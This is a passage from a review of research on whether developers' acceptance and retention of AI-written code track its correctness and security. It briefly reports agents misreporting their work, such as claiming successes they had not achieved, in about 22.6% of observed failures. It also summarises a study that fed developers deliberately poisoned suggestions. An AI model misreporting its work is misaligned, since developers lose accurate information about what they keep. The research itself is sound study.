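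Veracode's headline figure of 56% is also hard to reconcile with the averages in its July report, which are 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones. The average for all of them can't be higher than 53%, so the two calculations may cover different sets of models. Either way, the claim that nearly half of all AI code contains a known vulnerability is too broad, because Veracode chose tasks prone to four particular flaws.

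Veracode's stalled average is consistent with the progress on SusVibes. Veracode averages over many models, most of them well behind the best, and doesn't tell them to write secure code. Endor Labs tests a few leading agents, gives them a whole project to read and asks them to follow good security practice. Some models also score much higher than Veracode's average. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, the highest in the July report.

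Neither company's results support judging whether code is secure by whether it works. Veracode's evidence on this is weaker because the company did not report whether the functions worked, and syntactically valid code can still fail to do its job. SusVibes directly tests both whether code works and whether it is secure.

### Whether agents can supply the missing signal

Developers who use agents may not need to find well-known flaws themselves. Before the user sees the code, an agent can write a test that enters `' OR '1'='1` as a surname, run a static analysis tool and repair any flaws it finds. Even a general instruction to follow security best practices can help. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that such an instruction substantially improved the security of server programs that agents wrote from scratch.

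Fable 5.1's work on Home Assistant, a home automation program, shows an agent at its best. The original program let anyone on the network read its error log. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the agent read the code that serves files and noticed that files served this way bypass the login check. It then wrote a version that requires a login, compared the program's behaviour before and after the change, and tested an unusual case. No other agent on Endor Labs' leaderboard had solved this task securely. Running code can confirm that an attack fails only after someone has thought of the attack, and Fable 5.1 found this danger by reading the code, well before its first edit.

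Agents don't yet find and repair vulnerabilities reliably. *SecProbe* (2026) tested them on 353 such tasks. The best agent, using GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in 28.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second. Many other attempts made partial progress. Agents seem to be better at finding confirmed bugs of all kinds, judging by the best of the review agents discussed earlier, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. An agent's failure to report vulnerabilities isn't good evidence that there are none.

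Asking an agent to consider security can also make it look worse to its users. Zhao and colleagues had SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 pick the most relevant risks from a list before writing any code.

| | Usual instructions | Naming risks first |
|---|---|---|
| Working changes, out of 186 | 106 | 93 |
| Working and secure | 22 | 27 |
| Working but insecure | 84 | 66 |

The agent produced slightly more secure code and considerably less code that worked but was vulnerable. But 13 fewer changes passed the functional tests, so a user who accepted whatever worked would have accepted the more careful version's changes less often. Telling the agent exactly which kind of flaw to avoid led to a smaller drop, with 103 working changes, of which 28 were secure. These results come from a 2025 model, and a stronger one may not lose as many working changes.

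Better self-testing also changes what a vendor can learn from an acceptance. If an agent fixes its own crashes and failed tests, users will have fewer obvious reasons to reject its work, and their acceptance rate should rise. A larger share of the errors that reach them will be ones the agent's tests missed, and users who run the program in ordinary ways will probably miss many of those too. Users' decisions will then provide less information about correctness than they did when the agent's mistakes were easier to see. Those decisions can still show that the agent solved the wrong problem, which its own tests may not reveal.

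Security scans could make up for some of this, depending on who sees the results. If the editor warns the developer about the database query, the developer may replace it with the parameterised version within a minute. Retention would then fall for the unsafe suggestion, as it should, although the fix would look the same in the telemetry as a change of variable names. If the agent runs the scan and fixes the query before showing it, the user's record won't show the flaw. A vendor could instead store the scan results next to each suggestion, which would measure security more directly than acceptance or retention but would still miss flaws that the scanner can't recognise.

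## Whether developers recognise insecure code

Without a security scan, developers have to spot vulnerabilities by reading the code. If the visibility view is right, they will accept insecure suggestions about as often as secure ones. The most direct test would be to show developers both kinds and compare how often they accept each. Most researchers have instead compared finished programs written with and without an assistant. These comparisons are relevant but don't measure acceptance directly, and their results are easy to misread.

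### Insecure suggestions and insecure programs

*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) separates two claims that people often confuse: that assistants generate insecure code, and that developers who use assistants ship more insecure code.

Plenty of evidence shows that assistants generate insecure code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites an early test in which Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios built around dangerous flaws. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure by design?*, show a file-upload function by GPT-4o that works correctly but lets a visitor overwrite existing files or upload a malicious program. Newer agents also leave many vulnerabilities in the code they write for the SusVibes tasks.

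Whether developers ship more insecure code depends on what they would have written themselves. Suppose a share *k* of a program comes from accepted suggestions, a share *w* of that code is insecure, and a share *h* of the developer's own code is insecure. Then

insecure share of the program = *kw* + (1 − *k*)*h*

An assistant makes a program less secure only if the code developers accept from it is insecure more often than the code they would have written themselves. If both are insecure 30% of the time, a developer who accepts every suggestion unread ends up with the same share of insecure code as before. Whether a study finds harm therefore doesn't establish whether developers recognise insecure suggestions. Even when a study does find harm, the developers may have rejected many bad suggestions and still accepted code that was worse than their own.

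### Four experiments with a comparison group

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) and *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) used versions of OpenAI's Codex. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) and *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used Copilot. The models in all four experiments are far weaker than current ones.

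| Study | Participants | Model | Tasks | Security measure | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Two raters graded each answer | Fewer secure answers on four tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | A weaker Codex | 11 functions of one C program | Three researchers counted flaws | Severe flaws per line at most 10% above the comparison group |
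| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, based on Codex | Two C problems | Two reviewers checked a list of possible flaws | No significant difference |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot, running on GPT-4o | Two Java tasks | Two reviewers checked for known misuses | No fully secure solution, with or without Copilot |

In both Copilot experiments, each participant did one task with the assistant and the other without it.

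### Less secure answers, with one exception

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 33 people could use Codex and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers were secure and how often people copied Codex's output into their programs.

| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without | Outputs copied by people without security experience | Outputs copied by people with it |
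|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 22% | 9% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern did not hold on the C task, where the groups' code was similarly secure, although people with Codex made more integer overflow errors (in which a number is too large for the space set aside for it). Nobody copied Codex's output directly on this task, partly because it kept producing JavaScript or Go, so the result is weak evidence about whether people accept insecure C code.

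After adjusting for experience, security classes and student status, Perry and colleagues found that Codex roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks (*p* = 0.056). No single task showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The group without Codex had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. The text reports that 36% of people with Codex and 7% without it wrote database code open to SQL injection (*p* = 0.041), but the paper's detailed breakdown gives 21% for those without it, so the 7% may be an error. A gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance in groups this small.

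On every task, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with Codex, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, average trust was 4.0 out of 5 for people with insecure answers and 1.5 for people with secure answers, though the secure group had only about four people.

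In Perry and colleagues' study, participants with security experience copied much less AI code on the encryption and database tasks, but not on the others. They may have recognised insecure code, or they may have been warier of all AI code. The researchers did not report whether the outputs these participants left out were the insecure ones.

The researchers also compared each final answer with the most similar Codex suggestion. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from that suggestion, while the other answers varied widely in how much they differed. Some people may have written their secure answers from scratch. But where people rewrote Codex's code to make it secure, a retention count would have counted the suggestion as a failure, and it would have counted insecure code left unchanged as a success.

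### What "at most 10%" means

Sandoval and colleagues gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can be dangerous. Three of the researchers then together read all the code without knowing who had used Codex.

The 10% in their headline result is a limit they chose before testing, not an increase they measured. They borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers use it to check that a treatment's side effects aren't unacceptably worse. For example, if the comparison group had ten severe flaws per hundred lines, the limit would be 11, and they would test whether the data rule out a true rate above 11 for the assisted group. The data ruled out a rate above the limit for functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual standard for functions that also passed the basic tests (*p* = 0.06). Later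 papers sometimes misreport this result. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, describe it as 10% more bugs.

The assisted students had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line than the other students, but about 6% more per compiled function (2.21 against 2.09). They also wrote more functions that passed the basic tests, 124 with 278 severe flaws, compared with 84 with 180 for the other students. Even if the flaw rate stays the same, people who write more code with an assistant will have more flaws in total.

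The study's records of accepted suggestions may explain why the rates were so close. Suggestions made up about 34% of the assisted students' code and contained 36% of its flaws, while code the students typed themselves made up 60% and contained 63% of the flaws. Both kinds of code were therefore about equally prone to flaws, so *w* was about equal to *h* in the formula above.

That doesn't show whether the students noticed anything. Sandoval and colleagues traced one serious error, in which a program may keep using memory after releasing it. It appeared in the finished code of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. These 24 students saw 230 suggestions containing the error and accepted 53, or 23%. The paper doesn't report how often they accepted sound suggestions, so we can't judge whether that rate is high or low. The count also leaves out students who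 avoided the error, who may have been better at spotting it.

The researchers also had Codex write whole programs, keeping the first compiling version of each function. Five of these programs had 2.02 severe flaws per compiled function, compared with 2.21 for the assisted students. Five programs are too few to show whether Codex alone or the assisted students wrote more secure code, but the result gives no sign that the students' choices improved security.

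### Acceptance on an easier and a harder problem

Asare and colleagues asked participants to write a sign-in function and a harder function that processes a file of transactions. The security score was the percentage of possible flaws that a working solution avoided. On the sign-in function, the median score was 82 both with and without Copilot. On the harder function, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three (*p* = 0.36).

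Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with the harder problem settled for any solution that worked, while Copilot's suggestions stayed as secure as before. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that Copilot had no effect. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

Participants accepted Copilot's suggestions at nearly the same rate on the easier problem (about 85%) and the harder one (84%), even though the average security score with Copilot was 77 on the easier problem and 57 on the harder one. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the problems allowed different flaws. Most participants were using Copilot for the first time, which may help explain why they accepted so many suggestions.

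### Professionals who knew that security counted

Mousavi and colleagues recruited freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience and told them they would be judged on both correctness and security. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server with JSSE, Java's standard library for such connections. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. This task used OAuth, a system that lets people give a program access to an account without revealing their password.

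Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people produced a working program with Copilot and 10 of 22 without, and the average times were 23 and 62 minutes. The gain in working programs remained significant after the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds (*p* = 0.007).

The reviewers found no fully secure solution to either task. These were the flaws in the connection task:

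| Flaw | With Copilot, out of 22 | Without Copilot, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated encryption protocol, or no version specified | 18 | 19 |
| Accepts any certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Does not check that the certificate belongs to the intended server | 22 | 22 |

A certificate is a file used to verify a server's identity. If a program doesn't check which server the certificate belongs to, an attacker with a valid certificate for another site can impersonate the intended server. The program still connects normally, so running it doesn't reveal the flaw.

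JSSE checks by default that a certificate is valid, and almost everyone kept that check. Developers have to add the hostname check themselves, and nobody did. The library's defaults seem to have mattered much more than whether the developer used Copilot.

In the Gmail task, participants stored the program's secret key without encrypting it. None of their solutions included three recommended protections, one of which stops an attacker from using an intercepted sign-in code. Two people working without Copilot also left the connection unencrypted, but nobody using Copilot did.

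Copilot had no significant effect on these flaws, but the design limited what the study could find. If every developer leaves out a protection when working alone, an assistant can't make the omission more common. A solution also had to have no flaws to count as "fully secure", so this measure didn't distinguish solutions with one flaw from those with five.

After each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had solved it securely. They agreed in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and the same number without it. They disagreed in three cases with Copilot and eight without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of those eight were on the Gmail task, where most participants without Copilot had no working program and so had another reason for doubt.

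Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, but none of the programs written with it were secure. Most people were satisfied with their code's security whether or not they used Copilot. A vendor's records of what code developers accepted and kept would probably have shown the improvement in function, but the developers' reactions would not have revealed the security flaws.

### How many insecure suggestions people accept

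*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how professional developers respond to deliberately insecure suggestions. Ten developers used a tool that writes whole pieces of code, and seven to nine of them accepted each of four flaws. Another ten used a tool that completes code as they type, and three or four of them accepted each flaw.

These figures are close to *b*, the share of bad suggestions that people accept, but there is no matching figure for secure suggestions. Even if the developers with the first tool accepted every secure suggestion, they filtered out very little insecure code. For example, if 20% of an assistant's suggestions were insecure, and developers accepted 80% of those and all of the secure ones, about 17% of the accepted suggestions would be insecure.

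In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 software engineers work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had just interviewed the engineers about security, which should have made them more alert to it. Only two engineers found security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that a function for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any concerns remained and learned that an attacker could overload the program with requests.

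The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Gemini made them less careful. One engineer was content with the result for the study but said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. Other participants may also have been more relaxed than usual.

### Asking for a security review

People rarely ask an assistant for secure code. Only 1% of the requests in Perry and colleagues' experiment mentioned security or safety. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, seven of the 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot, five of them only by copying the wording of the task. Bappy and colleagues report in one place that none of their 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request, and in another that two did.

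The two freelancers who deliberately raised security with Copilot got mixed results. One asked for a security review of a working Gmail program, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained all three connection flaws, including code that accepted any certificate. When the developer asked it to check again, Copilot fixed the certificate flaw.

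Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol, and the only case where the code accepted any certificate. It added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. In 45% of the remaining cases it only gave relevant advice, so about a third of the programs missing this check got neither a fix nor a warning.

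The review helped much less with the Gmail programs. Copilot recommended protecting secrets, but it could not undo the developer's decision to store the key in the program. It suggested using hidden files or restricted permissions to protect stored access tokens, which let a program into the account, but the researchers considered these measures inadequate. It did not mention the three missing protections. A developer who asked for this review might reasonably have concluded that the sign-in process was sound.

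Requests for security have helped in other experiments too. Bappy and colleagues describe a study by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines led developers to use less insecure code from ChatGPT. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports that small changes to the request were the most effective remedy in 360 runs by Deng and colleagues, which varied the agent, the model and the request. But on SusVibes, asking an agent to name the risks first produced only slightly more secure code.

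A review by a current model would probably catch more than GPT-4o did. But someone has to ask for the review, and developers have little reason to ask if they already believe their code is secure.

### Why the results differ

Differences in programming language and task probably explain part of the disagreement. Sandoval points out that people write so many flaws in C, with or without an assistant, that a difference between groups can be hard to detect. A study of web programs, where injection and login flaws dominate, could reach the opposite result. Perry and colleagues found fewer secure answers with Codex on four tasks, three in Python and one in JavaScript. On some of these tasks, a single choice, such as which library to use for signing a message, could determine whether the answer was secure. Codex often chose unsafe libraries, and many people kept them.

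Task difficulty affects whose code gets assessed, because Asare and colleagues scored only working solutions, and Mousavi and colleagues reviewed only those that worked or needed minor repairs. People who finish a hard task without help tend to be more skilled. In the Gmail task, more experienced programmers were significantly more likely to succeed. The finished programs may therefore come from a broad range of Copilot users but only the best of the unaided developers, which would make Copilot look worse for security than it is.

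Knowing about a particular flaw may also help developers more than general experience does. Across Perry and colleagues' five tasks, people who had never taken a security class wrote somewhat less secure answers (*p* = 0.049). In Bappy and colleagues' smaller study, the developers who missed flaws came from groups that entered the profession before, during and after AI assistants arrived.

The wording of a request can change the result even when the model and task stay the same. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, about a third of requests closely repeated Codex's previous output. Participants often accepted the responses to these requests, but requests that led to secure answers were much less likely to be of this kind. Repeating the output can carry an early flaw, such as an unsafe library, into every later version. Participants who wrote the function's first line themselves or asked for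 small helper functions more often ended up with secure code.

The choice of measure can reverse which group appears to write more secure code. Suppose an unassisted student writes a function in 10 lines with two flaws, and an AI-assisted student writes it in 20 lines with three. The assisted student has fewer flaws per line but more per function, and if any flaw makes a function insecure, both functions are insecure.

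### Misjudging security without AI

Developers were poor judges of security long before they had AI assistants. Klemmer and colleagues cite research by Acar and colleagues on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only 17% of the posts examined contained secure code, and developers copied insecure examples into their software. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, nine of the ten developers who worked without any assistant wrote a database query vulnerable to SQL injection.

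Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals in 2023 and 2024, most of whom distrusted the security of AI suggestions. They still used assistants for security-critical work and said they checked the suggestions much as they would check a person's code. People often miss flaws in human code, so these checks may miss flaws in AI suggestions too.

Experiments conflict on whether assistants make overconfidence worse. Perry and colleagues found that people with Codex were more confident in less secure answers. Those who wrote insecure encryption code rated their belief that it was secure at an average of 3.5 out of 5 with Codex and 2.0 without. Mousavi and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of Copilot on whether developers recognised that their code was insecure. The second study is more relevant to working developers because it used professionals and a newer model,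 but it could have missed a moderate effect. Even without Copilot, most developers in that study believed they had solved the task securely, so they would have had little reason to reject the same code if an assistant had suggested it.

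## Whether code that is kept is more correct or secure

One clear advantage of retention over acceptance is that it leaves out much of the code that developers accept only to read properly or to use as a draft. In RealHumanEval, retention also matched the models' time savings more closely than acceptance did.

Kept code is more correct than accepted code only if developers remove defective code at a higher rate than sound code. Suppose 10% of accepted code is defective. If developers later remove 30% of all code because their plans change, 10% of the remaining code is still defective. If they remove 60% of the defective code and 30% of the sound code, the defective share falls to about 6%. The retention rate is 70% in the first case and 67% in the second, so it is a poor measure of how well developers filter out defects.

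The most direct test would be to look for defects in both the code developers kept and the code they removed. Researchers have mostly looked instead for vulnerabilities and later bug fixes in kept code, and compared agents' code with people's code or one way of working with another.

### More code kept, more vulnerabilities

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both retention and vulnerabilities in one collection of real work with coding agents. The version updated in September 2026 has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had chosen to install a tool from Entire.io that saves their sessions and records whether each committed line came from the agent or the developer.

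The researchers divided the sessions by who wrote the committed code. In the human-only sessions, developers used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or finding bugs.

| | Agent wrote at least 99% | Shared | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 41.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Agent-produced lines that developers committed | 65.0% | 55.9% | – |
| Same, leaving out lines the agent itself replaced | 69.9% | 62.6% | – |
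| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Developers kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, yet those commits introduced about three times as many detected vulnerabilities per line as commits from shared sessions. Someone choosing between the two ways of working by retention would have picked the less secure one. After subtracting the vulnerabilities that commits fixed, the rates are 0.39 for sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.07 for shared sessions and 0.08 for people writing alone, so shared sessions did about as well as people writing alone.

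Baumann and colleagues warn that users may have kept more of the agent's code because it was closer to what they wanted, or because they scrutinised it less. The vulnerability figures are consistent with less scrutiny, but they don't rule out a closer match, since insecure code may still be what the user wanted.

Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts in all three kinds of session, including the kind where they left the writing to the agent. Users who left the writing to the agent may have been checking what the program did without reading the code.

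Developers can only object to problems they know about, and agents sometimes hide them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, including those in the first release of SWE-chat, for failures that developers visibly objected to. In 22.6% of these failures, the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming a success it hadn't achieved. A developer who believes such a report will probably keep the code, and the failure will then be missing from the study's count.

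### What the vulnerability counts include

To count vulnerabilities, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, in a file the commit had changed. This method doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit the findings.

One rule produced a third of the findings. It flags automated build scripts that refer to an outside component by a version label its owner can move. Someone who took over the owner's account could make the script run malicious code, which is a real risk but not a flaw in the program itself. Leaving the rule out would not change the ratios between kinds of session if it produced a third of the findings in each. The gap between them would shrink if agents triggered the rule mostly while setting up new projects on their own.

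The human-only rate may also be misleadingly low. The overall rate was 0.13 per 1,000 added lines, very close to the human-only rate. If the overall rate pools all the lines, commits written almost entirely by agents can have supplied only a few percent of them, and human-only commits must have contained far more code. Very large commits often include copied libraries or generated files, which would lower the rate per line without showing that people write safer code.

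Differences in the work could explain some of the gap too. A new web application with logins and file uploads offers many more chances for a vulnerability than a small change to a calculation. The rates are not adjusted for the task, the programming language or the developer's experience. Developers who publish their agent sessions are also an unusual group, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The collection usually omits sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything, so the retention figures are probably too high.

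The share of agent-produced code retained in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in the September release. Better models may be one reason, but the number of repositories also more than tripled between the two releases, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that agents' code improved.

A study with more careful checks found less difference between AI and human code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' own account of the study, covers 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that ChatGPT wrote for developers in 2024 or earlier. Several scanners flagged possible flaws, and the researchers checked each warning by hand. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files and concluded that the AI code was about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' own. The snippets came from chats and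 were often incomplete, and the developers had not necessarily kept them. The result is a reason not to treat every scanner finding as a vulnerability, though it doesn't contradict SWE-chat.

SWE-chat is therefore good evidence that high retention and high rates of scanner findings can occur together. It can't show whether developers removed vulnerable code more often than secure code, because it scanned only the code they committed.

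### How long agent code lasts

Many flaws surface only after code has been in use for a while. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects through merged pull requests, mostly in the first half of 2025. They followed each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

Within the same project, agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's lines to change at any given moment (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request counted equally. When every line counted equally, a few very large pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither result supports the common worry that projects merge agents' code and soon throw it away.

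Rahman and colleagues point out that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects. Their attempt to predict changes suggests that it may also stay unchanged because people rarely edit the file it is in. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether anyone would later change it than the code in it, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The model that used the code looked only at which words and symbols it contained, so it could easily have missed differences in quality. Still, even excellent code is likely to change soon if its file is edited often, and bad code can last for years in a file nobody opens.

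Deleting code isn't always a sign of failure either. *Agentic Much?* (2026) suggests that because agents make code so easy to produce, developers can build several versions of a feature, learn from them and throw most of them away. The discarded versions would lower the agent's retention rate even if they helped the developer choose the right design.

Researchers disagree on whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman and colleagues show that much of this disagreement could come from how researchers measured survival. They analysed nearly the same code in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to compare lines or whole pull requests. Code from Copilot and other agents that developers supervise lasted longer than human code in almost all estimates, though many of the differences were not significant.

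Results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the method. A single pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines, and only about 5% of those lines changed. In comparisons across projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally and 1.19 when every pull request did. Counting lines equally but including only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, which excluded the largest one, raised the ratio to 1.70. Few of these differences were statistically significant after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

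A vendor that calculates retention by lines has the same problem. One large change that nobody touches can keep the retention rate high even if developers had to repair hundreds of small edits.

### Bug fixes after the merge

A better sign of defects is whether developers later have to fix the code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked both survival and fixes in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line that a later commit changed or removed, they classified the commit's purpose from its message and files.

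Agents' lines and people's lines lasted about equally long (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days of merging, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

These results are evidence against the idea that survival tracks correctness, because two groups of code with similar survival had different bug-fix rates. By the end of the study, developers and agents had changed or removed about 24% of agents' lines and 34% of people's lines for any reason. Bug fixes were a small part of these changes, so a retention rate mostly reflects new features, reorganisation and other ordinary work.

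The bug-fix result depends on how researchers identify a fix. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own projects, agents' code received corrective changes at 1.37 times the rate of human code if language models classified the commits, but at 0.68 times if keywords took priority. Neither figure differed significantly from 1. The first deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, but it still leaves the size of any difference very uncertain.

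Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used a stricter definition of a fix. They looked for later pull requests that edited the same file within 30 days and were labelled as fixes. Two people judged whether each one in a sample repaired a problem the earlier pull request had introduced, and a language model judged the rest. About 23% of merged agent pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

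For the comparison with people, they used pull requests merged over the same period in the first half of 2025:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a confirmed fix within 30 days | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is reasonable evidence that merged agent code from that period needed more repairs, though more than 96% of the pull requests had no confirmed fix within the month. The true fix rates are probably higher for both groups, since the method misses later fixes and fixes made in other files.

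More fixes could also mean that teams using agents repair more of the bugs they find. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that in 70% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests, the same agent opened both the original request and the fix. If asking an agent for a repair takes a minute, a team may fix a small bug that another team would leave alone. The second team's code would then show higher retention and fewer later fixes.

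Developers also undo some changes completely by reverting them. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines were reverted at a 42% higher rate than people's, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to more than three times as high. Reverts may be too rare to compare agents with people reliably, even across 182 projects.

### Flaws that remain and flaws that disappear

Xia and Miller also scanned each commit for security problems. After adjustment for differences between projects, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings per line of source code as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. These gaps are much smaller than the nearly fourfold gap between the extremes in SWE-chat.

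If developers noticed the additional problems, they should have made more security fixes to agents' lines. The estimated rate of security fixes was 20% higher for those lines, but the interval ran from 18% lower to 75% higher. This result is consistent with both the visibility view and the possibility that developers fixed all the additional problems.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems instead of lines. The researchers ran static analysis before and after about 302,600 commits by AI assistants and found that the commits introduced 484,366 problems. Nearly 90% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

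About three-quarters of agents' lines survived in Xia and Miller's study, while less than a quarter of the problems survived in Liu and colleagues' study. These figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that developers remove flawed code faster than other code. Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, including drafts that might never have reached the main version, and some edits near a problem could make it look as if it had gone. A fair test would track lines with and without problems in the same files.

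One of their examples shows that code developers remove is not always harmful. Copilot wrote code that passed a command to the operating system in a way that can let an attacker add commands, and developers later replaced it to improve security. But the command was fixed text with no user input, so an attacker could not have exploited that line. The replacement was good practice, but a measure of retention would have counted it as a rejection of Copilot's code.

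In the other example, Copilot replaced a number in a test program for Intel's RealSense cameras with a named constant, but never defined the constant. The program crashed when it reached that line, which stayed in the project for more than three weeks before a maintainer fixed it. The line would have counted as a success if measured by retention after ten minutes, or even two weeks.

### When maintainers are stricter than tests

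Maintainers have to accept an agent's pull request before anyone can measure how long its code lasts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how demanding maintainers can be in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems discussed earlier. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

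The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Across the five models, the adjusted score was on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem properly or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer's rejection is therefore poor evidence that code is incorrect, though maintainers do catch errors that tests miss.

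METR also asked maintainers to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of those problems. In this experiment, acceptance was very good evidence that code would pass its tests, but passing the tests was much weaker evidence that a maintainer would accept it. This strongly supports the correctness view, at least when experts review small changes to projects they know well.

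Everyday review is often less careful than the review in METR's study, where METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. The original human solutions in that study also changed only about 17 lines on average. Agents now deliver much larger changes, often without any recorded comment from a person.

METR put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after the first review. Some of the rejected code needed only tidying, which an agent could probably have done if asked. Newer models may also need less tidying, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

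Evidence that stricter review leads to better merged code is mixed. In Xia and Miller's study, agents' lines were changed sooner relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in the unreviewed share. But this result covers changes of every kind, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

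Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and attracted fewer comments. Within the same project, however, pull requests with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, and pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing one. Difficult changes probably need more work before and after merging, so a long review may be a sign of a risky change even if it removes some of the errors.

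## Whether satisfaction and trust follow measured quality

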